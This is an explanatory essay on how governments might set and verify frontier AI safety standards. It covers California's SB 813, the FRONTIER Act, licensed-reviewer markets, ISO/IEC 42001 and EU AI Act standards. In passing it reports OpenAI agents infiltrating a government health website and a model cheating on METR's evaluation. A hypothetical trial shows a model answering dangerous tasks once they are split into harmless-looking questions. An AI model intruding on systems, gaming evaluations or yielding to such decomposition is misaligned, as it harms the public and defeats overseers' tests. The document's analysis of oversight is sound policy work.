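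### What California still has to legislate

Newsom has already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. But officials need new legislation before they can impose the baseline standards, order a shutdown or cap automated AI research. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra made no commitment in September but now promises to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that Becerra also welcomed state standards and independent verification but did not mention the cap on AI research.

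By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it take effect as soon as it is signed, but only with a two-thirds majority in both houses, and Wiblin expects that requirement to make the strongest rules harder to pass. In a special session, a simple majority could pass a law that would take effect about three months after the session ended. Companies could also sue, and Wiblin expects them to argue that the rules violate free speech, reach beyond California's borders or deny them due process when the state orders a shutdown.

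### Illinois, Australia and the joint statement

Illinois has moved faster than California on compulsory audits. Its law, SB 315, requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary from the law firm Baker McKenzie. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the law with those of California and New York, which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. If auditors measure compliance against the company's own framework, as that approach implies, the company decides what is acceptable and the auditor reports whether the company kept to it.

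Australia's government announced its plan on 10 November 2026, after OpenAI agents infiltrated a government health website. The government considered OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated rules as the technology changes.

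A new Australian regulator would enforce these duties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. This split is sensible because the regulator would not need to employ every specialist itself. The government has claimed the authority to write an acceptance level, but it has not yet written one. It also has not said what counts as a serious risk, which companies the law would cover or what an independent evaluation must include.

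Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement in favour of mandatory audits. In October, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted such audits while lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do. A joint statement doesn't legally bind developers, so each country would still have to pass a law and decide who writes the limits and the tests. Neighbouring countries could easily decide differently.

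### The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July with four colleagues. It would write an acceptable level of risk into law by requiring a developer's safeguards to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both.

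Suppose, for example, that a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and could cause an accident costing $1 trillion. On a simple calculation, the expected loss is the probability of the accident multiplied by its cost. The model would pass at a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, when the expected loss is $1 billion, and fail at 1 in 20, when it is $50 billion. The dividing line is 1 in 50, so the model would pass even with a 1-in-60 chance of causing the accident each year.

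Many people would find that result alarming, particularly if they bore the risk while others received the benefits. The bill does not prescribe this formula, and an official could give extra weight to deaths or extreme losses. But the official would then be making a large part of the value judgement that Congress appears to have made already. Also, no one can currently estimate the probability of such an accident precisely enough to tell 1 in 40 from 1 in 60.

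The bill divides the rest of the work as follows:

1. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security sets minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and reviews them at least once a year.
2. Each large developer names the thresholds it will use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. Private reviewers who want a licence propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The under secretary decides whether these are adequate, and must revoke a licence if advances in technology make the methods obsolete.
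4. The largest developers hire a licensed reviewer, which reports at least every six months on whether their safeguards meet the statutory test.

The requirement to revoke licences for obsolete methods is a good response to the kind of failure METR encountered with GPT-5.6 Sol, provided that the under secretary's staff can recognise such failures. The largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a reviewer, so even if licensing took no time, the first compulsory assessment might not begin until 18 months after enactment. The bill went to House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Congress has not passed it.

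| Proposal | Who writes the acceptance level | Who writes the test method | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California report | The state | Licensed reviewers, working from state standards | Recommendations that need legislation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly each developer, in its own framework | Probably the developer and its auditor | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
| Australian plan | Probably parliament or the new regulator | Undecided | Announcement without a draft law |
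| Joint statement | Each country for itself | Each country for itself | Not binding on developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress in general terms; developers name capability thresholds | Licensed reviewers, with federal approval | Bill before Congress |

### What $10 million a year can buy

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

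Brundage and colleagues estimate that a high-assurance audit costs several million dollars a year for each developer. If it costs $3 million, CAISSI's budget would pay for audits of three developers and leave $1 million for everything else, including writing standards.

The UK AI Security Institute's budget, at eight times CAISI's, would be roughly $80 million. Auditing all twelve developers that had published safety policies would cost $36 million, so an institute of this size could plausibly do serious work on standards as well as tests. But no British law entitles the institute to examine a frontier model, so it depends on companies to cooperate. The American centre also lacks that legal power, and it doesn't have the money to do both kinds of work.

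Governments can build technical expertise when they choose to pay for it. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the results and uses them to set national standards. AI has no equally settled test, and making a poor test compulsory would not improve it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake that the agent made along the way. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want, and that people disagree even about which risks matter most.

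### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Even a regulator with far more money and authority than CAISI can come to depend on the company it checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes US aircraft safety rules and certifies new aircraft. It has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work, because it cannot employ a specialist for every component. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 employees doing this work.

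The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it too high. Under FAA guidance, more serious failures must be rarer. A "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight, so it classified the failure as major rather than catastrophic, which made the requirement 10,000 times looser. MCAS could act on the reading of a single sensor. When Boeing later gave the software much greater control, key FAA officials did not learn of the change.

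In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. By then Congress had passed a law that gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

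The public limit stayed strict on paper, but Boeing's classification determined which part of it applied. The FRONTIER Act leaves a similar gap, because each developer would define the thresholds at which a capability counts as potentially catastrophic. Delegation had worked well enough in aviation for many years, and the FAA could not have done all the work itself. But it needed enough engineers, with enough information, to challenge the assumption about pilots. An AI regulator would need the same ability to challenge a company's account of what its model can do.

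### Political interference

Elected governments can steer the officials who write the rules. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. If both are right, the centre would be better funded but less trusted.

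The FRONTIER Act would also give politicians the final decision in an emergency. The secretary of commerce would have to consult the under secretary before suspending a dangerous model, but would not need the under secretary's agreement. The secretary would have to give written reasons, which offers some protection against an arbitrary order but less against a secretary who ignores a warning and issues no order.

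State politics can be just as unpredictable. Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, used the announcement of California's recommendations to attack President Trump, though that does not make the recommendations wrong. Becerra's change of position within two months shows how quickly the prospects for a state standard can shift. A company planning a long training run would find it hard to know which rules will apply when the run ends.

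### Conflicting state rules

In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say they want one national standard instead of a patchwork of state regulations. The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, with a three-year limit on state rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override the frontier AI laws of three states.

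OpenAI has made a similar proposal, which would copy the main state requirements into federal law, override state laws and strengthen the federal testing centre, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

When state rules differ, a company can sometimes satisfy them all by following the strictest. California now allows 15 days for most incident reports and may soon allow only 48 hours, while the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours. A company that reports within 48 hours would meet all three deadlines. Different test methods would cause more trouble, because a developer might have to repeat similar evaluations for each state, taking up scarce specialists' time. Two states could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

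A single federal standard would solve that problem, and it would have a stronger democratic claim than California's, since people in other states bear the same risks but cannot vote for California's governor. But if Congress overrode the states and left CAISI at its present size, companies would face one clear rule and hardly anyone would be able to check whether they followed it. Congress would do better to build federal capacity before overriding the states. The FRONTIER Act offers a partial compromise by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers under the federal rules.

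### How a Carnegie study would divide the work

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports a division of labour based on SB 53. Companies would design and run their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, and would disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies would verify the companies' claims about risks and check whether their safeguards work. The approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an earlier expert panel wrote for the state.

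The study's main argument is that lawmakers may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, but may expose society to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure and verification give them evidence for better rules later. Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 insufficient and want California to strengthen its network of reviewers, obtain better information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

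Several contributors to the study have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write it, now works for Anthropic, and Michael Chen, another of the writers, works for California's Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, so their new jobs are weak evidence of bias, but the moves show how few people AI companies and government have to recruit from.

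The Carnegie approach suits test methods well, because companies can change a test quickly and a public verifier can object if the new one is worse. It is less convincing for acceptance levels, because even verified evidence about a risk doesn't settle how much of that risk the public should have to accept. About a week after the study came out, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set the minimum now.

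## Should governments set goals and let licensed reviewers write the tests?

A legislature can decide how much risk is too much without knowing how to measure it. In a "regulatory market", the government sets the acceptable level of risk and licensed private reviewers compete to measure it. Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts who advised California's governor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The idea has since influenced the FRONTIER Act and bills in several states. California's SB 813 includes government-approved reviewers but not the public goal they are supposed to meet.

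### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, a paper they updated for a law journal in 2026, start from two weaknesses in current AI regulation. Governments struggle to turn broad legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough, which they call a technical deficit. When governments leave the details to industry, private engineers end up making choices about values that voters cannot correct, which they call a democratic deficit. Their remedy has five steps:

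1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.
2. Private reviewers apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several of them.
3. Every developer must hire one of the licensed reviewers, and may switch to another.
4. The reviewer writes detailed requirements, monitors the developer and can collect fines.
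5. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a reviewer that falls short.

These reviewers, which Hadfield and Clark call private regulators, would have more power than ordinary auditors. They would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because all of them must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep their licences. The model depends heavily on officials being able to measure that outcome, because otherwise a reviewer could cut its price by looking less closely rather than by working more efficiently.

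The market is meant to attract money and talent to AI testing. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public employees have the incentives and the freedom to take risks needed to invent new testing technology. An engineer who has built safeguards inside an AI company could leave and start a business that checks such safeguards. Clark's employer, Anthropic, would have to buy these services, so he has an interest in how the market works, though the proposal would also impose a cost on Anthropic that it can now avoid.

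Hadfield and Clark apply the model to biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would grant licences under a general principle: the tests must warrant high confidence that attackers cannot use a model to increase their ability to produce certain toxins. The group would decide what "high confidence" means and replace the principle with more specific requirements as it learned more. This is a sensible start, but it shifts much of the decision about how much risk to accept from elected officials to experts. The democratic deficit would shrink only if someone accountable to voters could overrule the experts.

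### What Fathom keeps and drops

The nonprofit Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation. According to AI Frontiers' essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Fathom worked from a version by Dean Ball, who calls his approach "private governance". In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a state or federal government still sets goals for safety and risk and authorises competing private bodies to write the technical criteria. Fathom calls these bodies IVOs, as SB 813 does.

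Fathom would let developers choose whether to seek certification instead of requiring them to buy review. A certificate signals that a developer has met a heightened standard of care. Fathom also promises "legal clarity" to companies that take part. One example is a draft bill discussed at an Ohio hearing, which, according to Citizen Portal, would create a rebuttable presumption in court for developers that complete the process. In a negligence case, this usually means the court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise.

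The legal benefit has to be enough to make developers join voluntarily, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require them to, and it is hard to decide how strong the protection should be. Weak protection will attract few developers, while strong protection will attract many but make it harder for people to win compensation if they are harmed by a model that a reviewer wrongly passed.

Fathom also gives reviewers no way to impose meaningful penalties without cutting off their own income, as Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, points out. A reviewer that finds a serious fault can refuse the certificate, but it will then probably lose the client. If it could fine the developer instead, it could punish the fault and keep the contract, although a developer that resented the fine could still move to a competitor the following year.

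Fathom accepts some compulsory verification. It welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which would make reviews compulsory, and wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps early. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* also defends combining voluntary and compulsory verification. Companies could opt in for everyday risks, such as unreliable office software, but verification of catastrophic risks would be compulsory, with a federal body setting the acceptable level of risk. This answers much of the objection to voluntary entry, provided that Congress passes the compulsory part.

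### How SB 813 changed before it became law

Fathom sponsored SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the legislature had by then removed much of the bill Fathom first supported. The 2025 version would have let the state attorney general designate private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that failed their requirements. Certified developers would have received a presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

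By July 2026 the bill proposed a public commission instead. The commission described in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) would have had seven members, including representatives of a large business, a small business, civil society and workers. It would have published minimum compliance standards for judging whether an AI system met existing state law, and advanced safety standards for judging whether it went substantially further, including whether its remaining risk was appropriate given its purpose, the people affected and the possible harm. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced standards.

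The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. It also complained that the bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure, with public comment and court review. Both objections were reasonable. The committee suggested specialist working groups and a formal adoption process, which would have dealt with them but made the commission slower.

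The legislature removed the commission and both kinds of standards on 24 August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still thought a California framework for IVOs was premature.

### What the signed law lets an IVO do

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the Government Operations Agency designate IVOs. The agency writes the designation criteria after considering existing standards and consulting working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Of the three layers of a standard, the state writes the reviewer rules and the reviewers write the test methods, but nobody sets an acceptance level.

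| Question | Hadfield and Clark | Fathom's model | SB 813 in July 2026 | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Government | Government | State commission | No one |
| Who writes the tests? | Licensed reviewers | IVOs | Commission sets criteria; outside experts can propose advanced standards | IVOs propose their own |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No | No |
| What can the reviewer do? | Set requirements and collect fines | Grant or refuse certification | Assess systems against published standards | Audit and report findings |
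| What help does a developer get in court? | Not part of the model | A presumption of reasonable care in some bills | The audit counts as relevant | The audit counts as relevant |

An IVO can decide how to assess a model and what to conclude. The law gives it no power to demand access, fine a developer or stop a release, and expressly does not require any company to hire one. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its methods, so outsiders could at least compare methods across IVOs.

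The legal benefit is small. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, whether the developer had an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A law firm writing on Mondaq calls the meaning unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause refers only to whether an audit took place, but a court would probably also want to know the result, and an audit that found a fault the developer never repaired could help the person suing.

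The agency can suspend an IVO for reasons that include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Using a test that misses a danger isn't expressly listed, though the agency could treat it as a sign of incompetence. Hadfield and Clark would decide whether a reviewer keeps its licence mainly by its results, which California cannot easily do until it specifies what results it wants.

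The law gave the agency until January 2028 to write its criteria, and Newsom's September order brought the deadline forward to 1 May 2027. No company has yet been able to choose between designated IVOs, so the effects of competition between them are still debated.

### One goal, two tests

Suppose a government decides that a model must not raise an untrained person's chance of completing a key step in making a dangerous pathogen by more than 5 percentage points, compared with using the internet alone. It licenses two hypothetical reviewers, Alder and Birch, which write different tests for this goal.

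| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Testers try to get the model to answer 1,000 dangerous laboratory questions | 600 untrained people attempt a harmless substitute task, half with the model and half with only the internet |
| Pass mark | Fewer than 20 usable answers | Success rate rises by no more than 5 percentage points |
| Time and price | One week, $200,000 | Ten weeks, $2 million |
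| Result | 12 usable answers | 30 of 300 succeed without the model, 72 of 300 with it |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

In Birch's trial the success rate rose from 10% to 24%. The 14-point increase has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 20 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the breach of the limit. Alder's testers asked for the dangerous steps outright, and the model refused nearly every request. Birch's participants broke the job into small, harmless-looking questions, and the model answered them.

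The developer chooses Alder. Alder costs a tenth as much as the trial and finishes nine weeks earlier, which is reason enough even if the developer doesn't suspect that its model would fail the trial. Alder's founders may sincerely believe that 20 usable answers in 1,000 correspond to a 5-point increase, though no one has checked whether this is true.

Birch now has to win back customers. It could save most of the cost of its trial by cutting it to 50 people in each group, but competition would then have weakened the better test. If the true success rate were 10% in both groups, the margin of error would grow from about 5 points to about 12, and the trial couldn't show whether a model stays within a 5-point limit.

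The same competition could improve both tests if officials occasionally ran a large trial on a model that Alder had passed. Alder could lose its licence if its verdict was badly wrong, so it would have a reason to study how people split up dangerous tasks and to rewrite its questions. If the new questions predicted the results of trials, developers could get a reliable answer in one week instead of ten weeks. Hadfield and Clark hope for this kind of invention, and a single official test would give nobody much reason to pursue it.

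### Whether frontier AI has enough customers

Competition also requires enough reviewers and enough AI developers. Hadfield and Clark warn that if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, a competitive market of reviewers will be hard to sustain. Each reviewer needs several clients and must be able to lose some of them without going out of business.

Frontier AI is close to that limit. Six companies signed the White House accord, and Connecticut's new pilot programme may approve up to five IVOs. If the six companies were spread across five reviewers, four reviewers would have only one client each. Each of those four would have a strong financial reason not to fail its client's most important model. Reviewers could also take on smaller developers or other kinds of AI, but a company that tests hiring software may not know much about biological weapons.

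It would help if reviewers could sell their services in several countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven reviewers that check whether facial recognition treats demographic groups fairly. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one puts cases before panels that resemble juries. Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the one that uses panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the three that look only at training data. Developers choose a reviewer based on where they want to sell, and each country keeps control of its own goals. American states could do the same. That would partly answer the complaint from TechNet, a technology trade group, that Ohio, Connecticut and California are each building their own framework, but it would reduce duplication only if states were willing to license the same reviewers.

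### The case against letting developers choose

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings and could go to a more compliant agency when one resisted. Scholl expects IVOs to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price. He adds that customers may not push for stricter review, because much of the damage from an AI system may fall on people who never bought it. The buyer of a building, by contrast, wants strict fire safety because their own property could burn.

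Hadfield and Clark also use the rating agencies as a warning, but draw a different lesson. They say the agencies were shielded from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight, while Scholl says the government had certified them. Both accounts can be right, because an agency can be officially recognised without anyone checking its ratings. Hadfield and Clark want the government to monitor results and revoke reviewers' licences. They also expect reviewers to expose competitors that cheat, which seems plausible if reviewers can see enough of each other's work.

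Scholl's most difficult point is that if the government assigned reviewers at random, developers could not look for a lenient one, but reviewers would lose their reason to innovate because a better or cheaper test would no longer win them business. This is less of a dilemma than he suggests, because a government could let reviewers compete for licences, or give more assignments to those whose tests had most accurately predicted later results. Reviewers would then compete to satisfy the government rather than the developer, although this would again require officials who can judge accuracy.

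Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, has argued that IVOs could "insulate the facts" from the coercive choices of politics. Scholl replies that good evidence on vaccines has not kept them out of politics, and he is probably right that no institution can guarantee that protection. Separating the two jobs is still useful, because people who disagree about how much risk is acceptable could at least argue from the same measurements, unless one side trusted Alder and the other trusted Birch.

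Freedman's argument about secrecy is stronger. After the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in July, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) noted in *Fortune* that the public knew of them only because the companies chose to disclose them. No independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. This supports giving outsiders access, but it counts against a voluntary scheme, since a company with something to hide can decline to take part.

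Ball, who now works for OpenAI, compares private governance to bank supervision. According to AI Frontiers' summary, supporters of such proposals generally argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and that rules fixed in advance soon become outdated. Ball has also supported a federal standard that would shield developers from most legal liability. If every client of a reviewer lost this protection when the reviewer lost its licence, developers would have a reason to avoid lenient reviewers. Without such a rule, a generous shield makes lenient reviewers more attractive.

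AI Frontiers agrees that developers should not choose and pay the organisations that certify them, and proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to demand good tests. The essay says SB 813 failed, but only the version with a liability shield failed.

Insurance would probably work best for harms that are costly but not ruinous. An insurer that has promised to pay up to $5 billion loses the same amount in a $10 billion accident as in a $1 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to worry more about the larger accident. The insurer would also need someone to tell it whether Alder's test or Birch's was right.

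### Whether officials can recognise a bad test

People can often judge work that they could not do themselves. A transport ministry can count a self-driving system's crashes without knowing how to train the system. If cars approved by one reviewer crash twice as often as comparable cars approved by another, officials have good evidence to act on within a year or so.

Officials have no such statistics for catastrophes. Suppose a good reviewer has five clients, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, and a bad reviewer has five clients with a 2% chance each. Over ten years, the good reviewer has about a 60% chance of seeing no disaster, and the bad reviewer about 36%. So after ten years without a disaster, officials would have very little evidence of whether they had licensed the good reviewer or the bad one.

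So officials would have to check whether the reviewers' tests work. They could give every reviewer the same model, in which specialists had planted a weakness, and see who found it. They could repeat a sample of reviews with a slower and more reliable method, as in the example of Alder, or have two reviewers examine the same model and investigate any disagreement. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for drones, where officials would try to break into systems that a reviewer had approved.

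All of this is easier than writing every test, but it still takes people who know how models fail, because someone has to plant realistic weaknesses and work out why two reviewers disagree. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more technical experts. They expect the burden to fall because officials might supervise five or ten reviewers instead of 1,000 companies. In frontier AI that advantage largely disappears, because there may be almost as many reviewers as developers.

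A government that knows too little to write tests itself would have trouble noticing when a licensed reviewer's tests didn't work. It could hire outside experts to check them, but otherwise it might find out only after an accident.

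## What can formal standards bodies and expert-drafted codes contribute?

Reviewers would disagree less about a model if they all had to use a method that outside experts had already examined. Formal standards bodies produce such methods for products ranging from screws to medical devices. In these bodies, experts from many countries negotiate a text until no important party still objects. The European Union has tried a quicker process for frontier AI, in which a few appointed experts write a code of practice after hearing comments from others.

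### How an international standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which have one vote each and send experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society. A standard normally goes through five stages:

1. A member proposes the standard. The national bodies vote on the proposal for 12 weeks, and several of them must promise to supply experts.
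2. A working group writes and revises working drafts, which can take a year or more.
3. The national bodies comment on a committee draft for at least eight weeks. If they disagree too much, the group writes another one.
4. The national bodies vote on a full draft for 12 weeks and can comment again.
5. They vote yes or no on the final text for eight weeks, although the committee can skip this vote if the previous one went well. ISO and IEC then publish the standard.

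The whole process usually takes about three years, and the voting and comment periods alone take at least 40 weeks if the committee skips none. METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. If a member had proposed a rule that month for scoring models that cheat, the standard would probably come out in mid-2029.

Formal standards take time to write, but they give companies and regulators in dozens of countries a text that their own experts helped draft. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

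### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work, not how well its AI must perform.

The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and considers how those systems could affect people and society. It then chooses safeguards, compares them with a list of 38 controls in an annex, and justifies any controls it leaves out. It must then audit itself, report the results to senior managers and correct any problems. An outside certification body checks all this and can issue a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

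The standard lets each organisation decide how much risk it will accept. Suppose two developers test whether their models help with writing malware. One will release a model if no more than 1 in 100 dangerous requests succeeds, and the other only if no more than 1 in 10,000 does. If both write down their limit, put a manager in charge, run the tests and keep the records, both can get the certificate, even though the first accepts a success rate 100 times higher.

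Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard allows for failures but requires a company to investigate them and fix their causes, so the hacking incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 don't show that it broke the standard. Customers can't take a certificate as proof that a model is safe, but it is still useful to a reviewer, because a company without records or clear responsibilities is very hard to audit.

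### What a harmonised standard does in EU law

European standards can have much more legal force. Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies. For the AI Act, this work falls to JTC 21, a committee set up in 2021 by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by requesting standards. The committee drafts them, and the Commission checks whether they match the law. If they do, the Commission publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows such a "harmonised" standard is then presumed to comply with the law, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who would have to show that the company had broken the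 law.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The standards are for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid, and they apply to a frontier model only when someone builds it into such a system.

The AI Act also only partly specifies how much risk is acceptable. It requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't say how much that is. Either JTC 21 must set a number, or each provider decides for itself, as under ISO/IEC 42001.

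### How JTC 21 missed its deadlines

The European Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and in April 2025 they said the work would run into 2026, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later.

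Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and has written about the committee's work, blames the delay partly on the size of the task. Hundreds of experts take part, and they have argued heatedly over working methods and participation rules. Existing international standards also don't cover some of the AI Act's requirements, so the committee could not simply adopt them. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for the quality management standard, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's.

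In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that the measures also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because broad agreement is a large part of the reason for giving a privately written text such legal force.

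The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, including governance, documentation and control over a system throughout its life. The Commission then published the standard's reference, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, almost three years and five months after the original request.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it claims that the standard "changes everything". The presumption of conformity applies only to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes. A company that sells hiring software and follows EN 18286 would still have to show in some other way that its data are suitable and its results accurate.

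Several of the remaining standards are now due by April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, and the Commission is writing interim guidance in case they are late again. The Commission's 2025 request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so it would have to extend or replace that request to cover work the committee finishes in April.

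The delays have also changed the law. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. It did so to allow time for the standards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Companies could hardly be expected to follow technical rules that did not exist, but the postponement meant that a committee's schedule partly determined when people would get protections their representatives had already voted for.

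### Who writes the European standards

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials are observers on JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not draft.

The complaint came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, which says a few large companies dominate the work. The group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission replied that it had no documents showing them. The Commission would find it hard to rebut the complaint without knowing whom the experts work for. But the missing documents don't prove that companies dominate the committee, and the consumer organisation ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the start. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called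 for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How 13 experts wrote the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those advanced enough to pose "systemic risks" of large-scale harm. JTC 21's current standards don't cover these duties. Until a harmonised standard exists, the Act lets developers use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

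The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, led the group on technical measures against systemic risk. The first consultation received almost 430 submissions, and about 1,000 people and organisations joined the process, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Participants could comment on every draft, but the chairs decided what to change without a vote, so no company or country could block the text.

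Work on the Code began on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version on 10 July 2025. It was ten weeks late, but the whole process took only a little over nine months.

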